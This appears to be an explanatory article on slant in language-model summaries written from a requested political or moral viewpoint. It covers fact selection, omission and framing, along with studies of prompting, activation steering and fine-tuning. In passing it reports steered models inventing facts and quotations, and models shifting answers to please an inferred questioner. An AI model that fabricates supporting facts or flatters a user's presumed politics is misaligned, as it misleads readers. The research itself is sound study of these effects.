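# Fact selection, omission and framing in summaries by language models given a political or moral viewpoint

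## What a viewpoint-conditioned summary is

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can summarize news stories and official documents. Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge now offer such summaries of news pages. A viewpoint-conditioned summary is one that someone has made a model write from a stated political, moral or institutional standpoint, such as a summary for conservative readers or one that a trade union might send to its members. The standpoint can be set through the prompt, changes to the model's internal activations, or training. The summary that the same model writes when nobody asks for a standpoint is its default summary. Researchers study which facts the model keeps and drops when given a standpoint, how it words them, whose voices it puts first, and how to detect these choices.

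A long report contains hundreds of facts and a short summary has room for only a handful, so the summarizer must choose. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had human raters score questions that a summary might answer from 1 (leave it out) to 5 (answer it among the first). The raters' instructions tied importance to an intended audience, and a viewpoint instruction changes this judgment of importance. The source and length stay the same, but the model has to choose facts as, for example, a union official would. No union official has read the document, so the model relies on its own idea of what one would pick, and that idea may be a caricature.

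### The minimum-wage example

In February 2021 the Congressional Budget Office, the agency that estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, published *The Budgetary Effects of the Raise the Wage Act of 2021*. The example below uses eight facts from this 17-page report. The figures are the agency's, but the sentences, the sorting into sides and the three summaries were invented for illustration, and no model wrote them.

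| Short name | Fact | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | The Raise the Wage Act of 2021 would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by June 2025. | Shared |
| Uncertainty | The bill's effects are uncertain and could be much larger or smaller than the Congressional Budget Office estimates. | Shared |
| Poverty | The bill would reduce the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million in 2025. | Supporters |
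| Workers below $15 | The bill would directly affect 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 an hour in 2025. | Supporters |
| Workers above $15 | The bill would raise pay for many of the 10 million workers who would otherwise earn slightly more than $15 an hour in 2025. | Supporters |
| Jobs | The bill would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers in 2025. | Opponents |
| Deficit | The bill would increase the cumulative federal deficit by $54 billion from 2021 to 2031. | Opponents |
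| Prices | The bill would lead employers to pass some of their higher labour costs on to consumers as higher prices. | Opponents |

The agency wrote that the bill would directly affect 17 million workers. Supporters would like to say that all of them would get a raise, but some would lose their jobs. The estimate of 1.4 million lost jobs is an average over many simulated outcomes. The median was 1.0 million, and the agency saw a one-in-three chance of a loss between about zero and 1.0 million.

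The neutral summary takes the bill, one fact from each side and the uncertainty:

> The Raise the Wage Act of 2021 would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by June 2025. In 2025, it would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers and the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million. Its effects are uncertain and could be much larger or smaller than the Congressional Budget Office estimates.

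The left summary takes the bill and the supporters' three facts:

> The Raise the Wage Act of 2021 would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by June 2025. In 2025, it would reduce the number of people in poverty by 0.9 million. It would directly affect 17 million workers who would otherwise earn less than $15 an hour that year, and raise pay for many of the 10 million who would otherwise earn slightly more.

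The right summary takes the bill and the opponents' three facts:

> The Raise the Wage Act of 2021 would raise the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour by June 2025. It would reduce employment by 1.4 million workers in 2025 and increase the cumulative federal deficit by $54 billion from 2021 to 2031. Employers would raise prices to pass on some of their higher labour costs.

Advocates treated the real report similarly. The Economic Policy Institute, in *CBO analysis confirms that a $15 minimum wage raises earnings*, said the increase would benefit 27 million workers. That figure adds the 17 million to the 10 million and drops the words "many of", so it overstates the agency's finding as well as selecting from it. The American Action Forum, in *Assessing CBO's Report on the Raise the Wage Act*, acknowledged that low-wage workers who kept their jobs would gain, then discussed long-term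 unemployment and prices. American Experiment, another critic, put the 1.4 million lost jobs in its headline and the 17 million affected workers in the text below.

### Slant without falsehood

All three constructed summaries would pass a fact check, but a reader of the right-leaning one would still come away with a worse opinion of the bill than a reader of the left-leaning one. The economics paper *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) makes this difference precise by treating a news outlet as a rule that turns the facts it has gathered into a report. One rule is biased to the right of another if a reader who expected the second rule, but unknowingly got reports from the first, would tend to shift her beliefs to the right. This definition compares rules with each other rather than with the truth, and it gives "unbiased" a meaning only in special cases.

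Gentzkow and his co-authors separate distortion from filtering. An outlet distorts when it could have reported the facts as they were but reported something else. It filters when its report is too small to hold all the facts, so it must select or coarsen them. Their example is coverage of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. In the opening lines, only Fox News mentioned eight captured Iraqis, only *The New York Times* mentioned the anger of local people, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian corpses at the hospital. Fox wrote that "at least 54" Iraqis had died and the *Times* "as many as 54". Choosing between the average and the median job loss is the same sort of coarsening, since either one reduces a wide range to a single number.

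Whether an omission counts as filtering or distortion depends on how much room there was. In the economists' model, an outlet that could have reported one party's scandal but hides it commits distortion, even though it prints nothing false. A language model that leaves facts out because it has only four sentences is filtering. If it had eight and still left out all of the opponents' facts, lack of room would no longer explain the omission.

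The distinction also determines whether one report can be better than another for every reader. A truthful report is at least as informative as a distorted one for any reader and any decision. Filtered reports can't be ranked this way, because the left summary is more useful to someone asking who would gain from the bill, and the right summary to someone asking what it would cost. Gentzkow and colleagues add that a middle-of-the-road selection rule has no special standing, which complicates measuring slant against a neutral text. They quote the economist Anthony Downs, who concluded in 1957 that purely objective reporting does not exist because a reporter must always select facts.

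### Four things that can change

The left and right summaries above differ only in *fact selection*, which is the choice of which facts from the source to include. They share only the Bill fact, and each fact is worded the same wherever it appears. Real summaries rarely differ in fact selection alone.

*Wording* can change while the facts stay the same. A model could keep the four facts of the neutral summary but write that the bill would "destroy" 1.4 million jobs or "rescue" 0.9 million people from poverty. Either verb would slant the summary while barely changing its content.

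*Order and emphasis* can change too. The neutral summary puts jobs before poverty, though nothing in the agency's report requires that order. Human journalism shows the pattern on a larger scale. In *Crossing the Aisle*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had annotators read 152 pairs of news articles, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's account of the same story, and mark the events that helped or hurt the outlet's own side. The helpful events came somewhat earlier in articles from both sides, and right-leaning outlets also tended to put the unhelpful ones towards the end. Headlines can also shift emphasis. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) used language models to label more than 140,000 articles from ten publishers and found that headlines often lean more Republican than the articles beneath them.

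*Source prominence* is the choice of which outlets, documents and speakers a summary cites, quotes or places first. It hardly arises in the minimum-wage example, where the agency is the only source, but a news story about the same report would quote senators, employers and perhaps workers. One of the story pairs that Zou and colleagues annotated is about a Texas abortion ban. *National Review* and *The Guardian* both quoted the Republican governor who signed it, but *The Guardian* also reported strong opposition from doctors and lawyers, which made the governor's words read as one side of a dispute.

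A sentence can belong to more than one of these categories, since a quotation adds a fact, a voice and someone's choice of words. The terms also overlap. Haider and colleagues use "framing bias" for everything an outlet does with a topic after deciding to cover it, including leaving out details. A narrower sense of *framing* excludes fact selection and means presenting an event with emphasis and wording that make some causes, values or judgements stand out.

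### Informational and lexical bias

The division between slant in the facts and slant in the words owes much to BASIL, a dataset of news articles that Fan, White and colleagues built for *In Plain Sight* (2019). They chose 100 events from 2010 to 2019 and took one article on each event from each of Fox News, *The New York Times* and HuffPost. Annotators who did not know the outlet marked every passage that tended to affect a reader's feelings towards one of the main people or parties in the story.

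*Lexical bias* is slant that comes from word choice, so an editor can remove it while keeping the meaning. For example, when Democratic candidates called for the release of the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, Fox News wrote that they "wasted no time". *Informational bias* is slant that comes from the content, so rewording doesn't remove it. The same Fox article added that several candidates were using petitions on the subject to collect supporters' email addresses. This detail suggests opportunism, though it would be innocent in an article about campaign methods. The annotators also classified HuffPost's description of a congressman as "an ambitious, sometimes savvy politician" as informational bias. The slant looks like a matter of vocabulary, but no paraphrase would remove it while keeping the meaning.

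Of the 1,727 marked passages, 1,249 were informational and 478 lexical. The lexical ones were concentrated in the first quarter of the articles, while the informational ones appeared throughout. Of the informational bias, 48.7% was inside quotation marks, where the outlet could attribute the opinion to someone else.

These proportions are rough, because two annotators working separately often marked different passages. Their overlap scores were 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias, where 1 is perfect overlap, and they settled the final labels through discussion. Annotators sometimes realized they had marked a passage as biased because they disliked the policy it reported. When they could not agree whether a detail was background or bias, they checked the other two articles on the event and treated the detail as probably relevant if either article included it.

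BASIL's method cannot capture what a summary leaves out, because annotators can highlight only what is on the page. Fan and colleagues accordingly defined informational bias as tangential, speculative or background material that an article includes. The right-leaning summary of the minimum-wage report leaves out poverty, so there is no passage to highlight. In *The Media Bias Taxonomy*, a review of research on detecting media bias, Spinde, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2023) list omission as a separate type beside informational bias, and complain that authors give similar concepts different names. For summaries, it is more useful to define informational bias broadly, as slant that comes from which true facts a text includes, leaves out or stresses. *Slanting omission* is the form of this bias in which a text leaves out facts that favour one side more often than equally important facts that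 favour the other. Leaving out a fact is not enough to count, since a summary leaves out nearly all of them.

### What the AllSides labels are

Studies that need thousands of articles with a known political leaning often use ratings from AllSides, a US company that rates news sources. Its methodology page describes five categories (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right) on a scale from −6 to +6, with Center running from −0.99 to +0.99. AllSides usually rates an outlet or a writer, and it uses two main methods. In one, a panel of six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right reads the outlet's homepage, headlines and articles from up to six months back, and each reviewer gives a score. In the other, a blind survey, members of the public rate articles with the branding removed, and AllSides averages their answers across political groups.

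The two methods can disagree. AllSides (2025) kept *The Epoch Times* at Lean Right in its December 2025 chart, although 623 survey respondents had rated the paper's news content as Center. One of the panel's reasons was that the paper omitted some stories critical of right-leaning figures, which is hard to see in a handful of articles. AllSides now rates more than 2,400 sources and warns on its *Media Bias* page that "Center does not mean better".

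Researchers commonly merge the five categories into left, centre and right. Many then give each article its outlet's label, which Haider and colleagues criticise because it hides differences between topics and events within one publisher.

### Requested viewpoints and unrequested leanings

The left summary is a good answer if the user asked for the case in favour of the minimum-wage bill, but a faulty one if the user asked only what the report contains. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction in its test of ChatGPT's answers. It counts "asymmetric coverage", meaning emphasis on one perspective or omission of others where several are legitimate, as bias only if the user has not requested a one-sided account. Judging a summary therefore requires knowing the instruction as well as reading the text. A third person who receives the summary without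 the instruction is like the reader in the economists' definition, who expects one rule and gets another.

Summaries can be politically slanted even when no viewpoint is requested. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles from the built-in tools of three browsers, without requesting a viewpoint. They then had a language model judge the slant of the articles and summaries. Most changes in slant were towards neutrality. About 28% of left-leaning and 33% of right-leaning articles received a less slanted summary, and neutral articles nearly always stayed neutral. But the tools toned down 41% of articles favourable to Republicans and only 23% of articles hostile to them. Xia and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects how the articles express the two stances.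 That is possible, but readers who rely on the summaries get the uneven result whatever its cause.

Merging several articles skews a summary in a different way. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports a test in which models received equal shares of left, centre and right articles in random order. An even-handed summary would have drawn about a third of its content from each group. In every model family tested, centrist material made up between 4% and 22% of the content.

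In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize each of 1,000 news articles under four prompts: faithful, centrist, left and right. They call the outputs "perspective-conditioned". The centrist prompt also asks for a viewpoint, and it may pull the summary of a partisan article away from what its author wrote. The faithful prompt is closer to a request for a default summary, so it provides a baseline for measuring how far the word "left" or "right" shifts a model's summary.

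## How strongly a viewpoint instruction moves a summary

Kennedy and colleagues set the viewpoint entirely in the prompt, with an instruction and a few worked examples. Researchers have also changed the political slant of models' output by adding a vector to their internal activations or by fine-tuning them (training them further) on partisan text. Most tests of those two methods used questionnaires or unfinished sentences, so their effect on summaries is partly guesswork.

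### Instructions and worked examples

The wording of an instruction such as "summarize this for conservative readers" affects how far the output moves. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B turned people's written opinions into social media posts. The experiment used seven versions of the prompt, ranging from one that opened with "You strongly support conservative views", through one with no such opening, to one that opened with "You strongly support liberal views". The more liberal the opening, the more the posts favoured traditionally liberal causes.

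A persona is a longer instruction that tells the model who it is and what it believes. It changes how the model represents words internally as well as which words it finally chooses. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) examined how models represent the 10,000 most common English words under liberal and conservative personas, and found that representations consistent with the persona form in the second half of the network's layers.

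Worked examples in the prompt illustrate what the user means by "left" or "right", so the summaries depend less on the model's default portrayal of a partisan. But the examples also reflect the judgment of whoever wrote them, and a mild right-wing example may lead the model to write mild right-wing summaries. Kennedy and colleagues put three fixed examples in their prompt, one each for left, centre and right, so their results measure the combined effect of the instruction and the examples.

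### Adding a vector to the activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or piece of a word. These are its activations. Activation steering changes them while the model writes. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested the method on summaries. To find a direction for sentiment, for example, they took 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in being positive or negative, and recorded the activations at the end of each text in one layer. The steering vector *s* is the average difference:

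*s* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(positive text) − *a*(negative text)]

Here *a* is the activation, and the sum runs over the *N* pairs. During summarization they added λ*s* to that layer's activations, where λ is the steering strength. A negative λ shifts the summary in the opposite direction.

Braun and colleagues tested steering on thirteen open models, with chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers as sources. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, but not political viewpoint. When a small Llama model summarized news, the average sentiment score was −0.08 under a neutral prompt and 0.27 under a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering alone gave 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering.

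Strong steering damaged the summaries. With Llama 8B, similarity to the reference summaries was steady at sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 but fell outside that range. Above 2, the summaries began to include invented facts that fit the target sentiment, such as happy events missing from the article, and at still higher strengths they repeated the same words. Prompting did almost no harm to quality. Combining steering with prompting worked best. Gemma 12B needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point with steering alone, but only 0.5 when it was also prompted for the same sentiment.

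Invented facts were a bigger problem when summaries were steered for sentiment than for readability, presumably because sentiment depends on what a text reports as well as how it reads. Political viewpoint also depends on both, so a strongly steered political summary would probably contain invented facts too.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a similar result in sentence completions. Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets in a set of 190,491 by members of the US Congress. Given one tweet from each party, the probe ranked the Republican one as more Republican 94.5% of the time. The difference between the two parties' average activations, the kind of vector that Braun and colleagues used, gave the correct ranking only 71.5% of the time at the same layer. The method that works for sentiment may therefore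 find a poor political direction.

Tam then pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 political sentences. For the sentence beginning "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would", the completion cited an Economic Policy Institute study of higher earnings for about 41 million workers when the model was pushed left, and a Cato Institute study that put the cost at $1,200 a year for the average family when it was pushed right. Even the weakest push produced an invented quotation from a Republican congressman. Some pushes did not have the intended effect. Completions opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, and a push to the right produced a defense of adding justices to the Supreme Court as constitutional. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used average differences, taken from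 the model's attention heads, and shifted answers to a political questionnaire in five languages, but multiple-choice answers cannot show whether a push also leads the model to invent quotations.

It is doubtful that a steering vector named after a moral viewpoint produces that viewpoint. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built vectors for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They gave three open models moral dilemmas and scored each answer for both frameworks. A prompt that asked for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's. The vectors moved both scores alike, because each acted mostly as a general request to apply some ethical theory. Anyone steering a summary towards a moral viewpoint should therefore also try the rival viewpoint's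 vector and check that the two summaries differ.

### Fine-tuning on partisan text

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the viewpoint persists without an instruction in the prompt, and users who receive a summary have no instruction to inspect. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes two partisan versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 passages, including articles from *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, book excerpts and synthetic answers. RightWingGPT was trained on text from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and its answers to four political questionnaires shifted to the right.

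Training data can also come from another model. *PoliTune* (2024) used Llama 3 70B to write an instruction that a partisan post could answer, then an alternative answer in line with the other party's views. Each pair therefore contains two answers to the same instruction from opposing political views. However, training on text written by models may weaken the viewpoint. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained models first on tweets by left-wing or right-wing senators and then, over several generations, on generated tweets. Their output stayed political but became less extreme.

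A model trained on *National Review* could pick up the magazine's vocabulary, its choice of facts or its favourite sources. Questionnaires can't show which of these it has learned, and the evidence on fine-tuned partisan models comes from questionnaires and short political texts, not summaries.

### The test of nine models

The four-prompt experiment published by Kennedy and colleagues in January 2026 provides the most direct evidence on summaries. It used 1,000 articles, drawn in roughly equal numbers from AllSides' left, centre and right categories, and each prompt asked for a summary of about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). Google's Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary left, centre or right. The table gives the share of summaries whose label matched the prompt.

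| Model | Left prompt | Centrist prompt | Right prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.953 | 0.924 | 0.834 |
| GPT-5 | 0.888 | 0.936 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.644 | 0.952 | 0.527 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.519 | 0.952 | 0.324 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.724 | 0.935 | 0.170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.249 | 0.913 | 0.070 |
| Phi 4 mini | 0.174 | 0.908 | 0.099 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.118 | 0.894 | 0.068 |

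Every model matched the left prompt more often than the right prompt. Grok 4 followed both most of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the left prompt but failed to follow the right prompt on about four articles in ten. Among the four small open models at the bottom of the table, only Ministral produced many summaries that Gemini classified as left, and none did well on the right prompt.

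The faithful prompt had no fixed target, so Kennedy and colleagues counted a match when the summary's label agreed with its article's AllSides label. The five commercial models scored between 0.409 and 0.442. Labelling every summary centre would have scored about 0.333 on this balanced sample, so Gemini could detect little of the articles' slant in the faithful summaries.

### Why most misses counted as centre

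When Gemini's label for a summary didn't match the prompt, the label was usually "centre". Gemini seldom labelled a summary "right" if it was written under the left prompt, or "left" if it was written under the right prompt. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models use cautious, centrist language, and that Grok is an exception because its developer, xAI, tries to avoid needless refusals.

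Some evidence suggests that training pushes models towards balanced text. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after such training. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote before training that it would "be a disaster for the American people", and after training it described the proposal neutrally. Across 84 prompts, training narrowed the range of scores on Tam's partisan direction more than fourfold. But none of these prompts asked for a viewpoint, so they show how the trained model writes by default. It may still follow a partisan instruction.

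GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily adopt a political viewpoint when answering questionnaires. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with twelve political personas and 70 questions. The models chose the neutral answer 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time with a radical left-wing one. Caution is therefore a weak explanation for centrist summaries, since a persona can nearly eliminate it, though writing a slanted account of real events may be a more sensitive request than ticking a box. GPT-5's answers also shifted more than Grok 4.3's, so Grok 4's lead in the summary test may reflect a readiness to write strongly partisan prose more than an unusual ability to adopt a viewpoint.

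The labelling may also explain this result. Gemini saw only the summary, so it could not tell what the model had left out of the article. The left and right summaries of the minimum-wage report in the previous section contain opposing facts but state them in equally neutral language, and a judge might reasonably label both centre. The table would then count them as failures even though the model had followed the instruction through its choice of facts.

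Conversely, a summary with neutral facts could be labeled "right" solely because of loaded verbs. Kennedy and colleagues list an analysis of word choice among their contributions but report no results from it, so their experiment cannot separate changes in facts from changes in wording. Separating them requires checking summaries against their sources fact by fact. The high scores under the centrist prompt are also hard to interpret, because Gemini also labeled most of the failed partisan summaries centrist.

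### How far to trust the judge

Gemini was both one of the nine tested models and the only judge. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own summaries, which ranked fourth among the five commercial models on both partisan prompts. Its accuracy is a larger worry. In a separate part of the study, all nine models labelled 12,000 news articles, and Gemini's agreement with AllSides had a kappa of 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With three equally common labels, that means they agreed on about 47% of articles. Like the other commercial models, Gemini used the centre label too often.

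Part of the disagreement may come from the AllSides labels, which are coarse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the nine, reached a kappa of only 0.221. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) reports similarly modest results for other models on AllSides labels. GPT-4o mini scored 50 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the labels; Gemini's 0.433 on the same measure is equivalent to 43. Fine-tuning on labelled articles raised GPT-4o mini's score to 72, so the text contains more information about the labels than a model uses without fine-tuning.

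The high scores in the table are more trustworthy than the low ones. A summary written to sound partisan should be easier to label than an ordinary news article, and Gemini labeled 953 of Grok's 1,000 left summaries as left, so those summaries must have had features that Gemini classifies as left. Gemini labeled only 68 of Qwen's summaries as right. Qwen may not have followed the instruction, or it may have slanted the summaries in a way that Gemini didn't detect.

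Kennedy and colleagues did not use human raters for the summaries, though doing so could have settled some of this. Even a panel of models is an imperfect substitute for human raters. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and three LLM judges rated the political stance of 100 model responses, chosen from the condition on which the LLM judges agreed least. The people's average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the LLM judges' averages. By comparison, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, checked their GPT-4o ratings of television news against those of trained human raters and repeated the main analysis with four other models.

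The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and no rerun on later models appears to have been published. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test with a different judge. Five small open models summarized 100 transcripts of US congressional proceedings under neutral, liberal and conservative prompts, and Qwen 3 32B scored each summary's neutrality from 1 (extreme bias) to 5 (no bias). The models' scores averaged 4.24 under the neutral prompt and 1.72 under the partisan prompts, though the paper's text gives 2.14 for the partisan prompts.

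Viewpoint prompts can strongly shift the summaries of small open models. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 4.66 to 1.11 under the liberal prompt and to 1.29 under the conservative one, although Kennedy and colleagues could barely shift a closely related Llama model. Much of the difference is probably due to the prompts, because Panchagnula and colleagues deliberately used loaded phrases such as "systemic oppression" and "traditional American values". Speeches in Congress are also more partisan material than news reports.

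Llama's score for covering the main facts also halved, from 4.01 to just over 2, and its score for coherence dropped just as far. The partisan prompts might have changed which facts Llama selected, but it isn't obvious why they would make its summaries less coherent. The judge may simply have marked partisan summaries down on everything.

### Why the right prompt worked less often

The gap between left and right appears in all nine models, and with 1,000 summaries per prompt it is too large to be chance. Safety training could cause it if developers had trained models to treat right-wing content as riskier. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment itself, the training meant to make models behave well, moves them to the left. It cites research in which models often gave left-leaning answers even to prompts framed to evoke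 conservative views.

Other questionnaire studies suggest that models do not resist right-wing cues more than left-wing ones. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, gave seven open models personas with an added political cue. Right-authoritarian cues moved every model in the intended direction and usually had the larger effect. Left-libertarian cues moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on economic questions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models shifted much more when told that the questioner was a conservative Republican than when given the opposite cue. The models that started furthest left shifted the most.

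Bućan and colleagues explain how a model can shift more under right-wing instructions than left-wing ones but reach the requested position less often. Six of their seven models started on the economic left. The strongest right-wing economic persona moved answers by 52 points on a 100-point scale and the strongest left-wing one by only 38, but the left-wing answers ended closer to their extreme, 8 points away against 11. The match rate in the summary test is similar to this final distance, since it records where a summary ended up and not how far it moved. A leftward start could therefore produce the gap in match rates even if models are no harder to move right than left. But it can't fully explain even the questionnaire results, because authoritarian personas moved answers further than libertarian ones and also ended closer to their target.

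For summaries, the evidence that models start out leaning left is mixed. *When Bigger Isn't Better* tested summaries of politically balanced sets of articles and found that Llama 3 and most Gemma 3 models leaned right, while small Qwen 2.5 models leaned left. Yet in the experiment by Kennedy and colleagues, both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 matched the left prompt more often. Grok fits the explanation somewhat better. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that it was the only one of eight models to the right of centre on average, though the margin was not statistically significant. Grok 4's gap between left and right was also smaller than GPT-5's or Claude's, but Gemini's was just as small.

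The examples in the prompt are a simpler possible explanation, which nobody has tested. Kennedy and colleagues used the same three examples throughout, so if the left one was more vivid than the right one, the difference would have affected all nine models. Bućan and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their personas to a common template and length. Rerunning the summary test with several sets of examples, or with none, would take little effort.

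The judge could also create the gap if it is more likely to classify right-leaning language as ordinary news prose than left-leaning language. Panchagnula and colleagues' results make it a little less likely that Gemini alone is responsible. Their Qwen judge also rated the conservative summaries less biased than the liberal ones, by a small margin for Llama 3 8B and a larger one for Llama 3.1 70B (2.00 against 1.30). But the liberal and conservative phrases in their prompts may not have been equally strong, which could again explain the gap.

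The explanation that models start out leaning left has the most evidence, but nearly all of it comes from questionnaires. The examples or the judge could also explain the result. A specific resistance to right-wing instructions seems the least likely explanation, because models readily move right when they answer questions.

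## Which facts are kept and which are left out

Kennedy and colleagues labelled whole summaries rather than tracking individual facts. The closest experiment that did track individual facts used court judgments and legal roles instead of news and political viewpoints. Knowing roughly which facts models keep when nobody asks for a viewpoint makes that experiment's results easier to interpret.

### What models keep by default

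*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* examined what thirteen models treat as important by having each one summarize the same document in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, on the assumption that it would drop the least important content first. The documents were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers and transcripts of meetings. Language models then wrote questions that summaries of such documents tend to answer, answered them from the full document and split the answers into single claims. A separate program checked which of these claims each summary expressed.

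The models dropped content in a clear order as summaries got shorter. For the clinical trials, the condition being treated usually appeared even in ten-word summaries, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often a topic came up across the documents did not predict how early the models dropped it.

The study measured agreement claim by claim with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When a model summarized the same document five times, alpha between its summaries was about 0.80 for the clinical trials and about 0.75 for the other texts. Agreement fell slightly as summaries grew longer, perhaps because every document has some moderately important facts that a model may or may not include when it has space. Models from the same family did not reliably agree with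 each other more than with models from other families, and all the models ranked facts by importance in a broadly similar order. If that default order favours one side, switching to another company's model may not help much.

The models' order may not be the right one. Experts in each field rated how important the questions were, and their ratings correlated only weakly with what the models included (0.24 on average, compared with 0.22 for a baseline that filled the summary with random content). The experts didn't agree closely with one another either, with correlations ranging from 0.60 for meetings down to 0.16 for astrophysics papers. What they rated as important may also differ from what they would put in a summary. None of the texts was a news story, and only some of the meetings were political, so the default order for a partisan dispute could be less stable than these figures suggest.

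### Legal summaries written for different roles

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them criminal cases and half private disputes. Each model summarized every decision four times, once with no role, once as a judge and once as the lawyer for each side. The lawyers were a prosecutor and a defence attorney in criminal cases, and attorneys for the plaintiff and the respondent in private disputes.

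The prompts differed in more than the role. The prompt without a role asked only for a summary. The judge and prosecutor prompts asked for the facts and then the legal arguments. The attorney prompts asked for the arguments that would help the client, then the facts supporting those arguments, and then replies to the other side's likely objections.

To measure selection, Cho and colleagues had language models extract the legally relevant facts from each decision and label each one favourable, unfavourable or neutral to the defence (in private cases, to the plaintiff). The models then checked which facts each summary expressed. This gave two measures. The inclusion rate is the share of all extracted facts that the summary contains. The favourability score is a difference between two such shares:

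favourability = share of favourable facts kept − share of unfavourable facts kept

Cho and colleagues calculated the same two measures for the steps in the court's reasoning.

The attorney summaries contained a smaller share of the facts than the judge summaries or those with no role. Short length can't explain this, because o1's defence summaries averaged 670 words, while its criminal summaries with no role averaged only 337. But the attorney prompts asked only for facts that supported the client's arguments. The lower share may therefore reflect that instruction, and changing only the role might have had less effect.

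The next table gives the favourability scores for the criminal cases, in percentage points. A positive score means a summary kept more of what helped the defence. Cho and colleagues used GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1 as evaluators, and included summaries written by lawyers for Swissblawg, a Swiss law blog.

| Summary | Facts (GPT-4o) | Facts (DeepSeek) | Reasoning (GPT-4o) | Reasoning (DeepSeek) |
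|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.7 | 4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Judge | 2.6 | 3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| Prosecutor | 0.1 | 1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Defence attorney | 1.2 | 4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Swissblawg | 1.2 | 4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

On facts, the defence attorney's summaries were only 1.1 or 2.2 points more favourable to the defence than the prosecutor's. In a decision with fifty facts that help the defence and fifty that harm it, this gap would be about one fact. It is no larger than the variation between the study's combinations of models. In private cases, summaries by the plaintiff's attorney were 1.6 or 2.5 points more favourable to the plaintiff than those by the respondent's attorney. The clearest effect was on reasoning in criminal cases, where defence and prosecution summaries were about seven points apart. In private cases, the two evaluators disagreed about which attorney's summaries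 had the more favourable reasoning.

Human readers saw a much larger difference. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten cases. They judged all of o1's defence summaries and fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries favourable to the defence. Some of this difference must come from the choice of arguments and the wording, which the fact score doesn't measure. The score also counts every fact equally, so omitting a confession affects the score no more than omitting the date of a hearing.

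In an earlier part of the study, o3-mini compared o1's summaries with the blog's and scored their bias from 0 to 10 based on what they had left out. The judge summaries averaged about 6.5. The prosecutor summaries averaged 0.15 points higher than the judge summaries, and the three kinds of attorney summary about half a point higher. The prompt described the blog's summary as neutral and the other as "tailored to support" the role in question. This could have raised the scores of the attorney summaries, because the attorney roles sound partisan.

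### What happened when the prompt asked for balance

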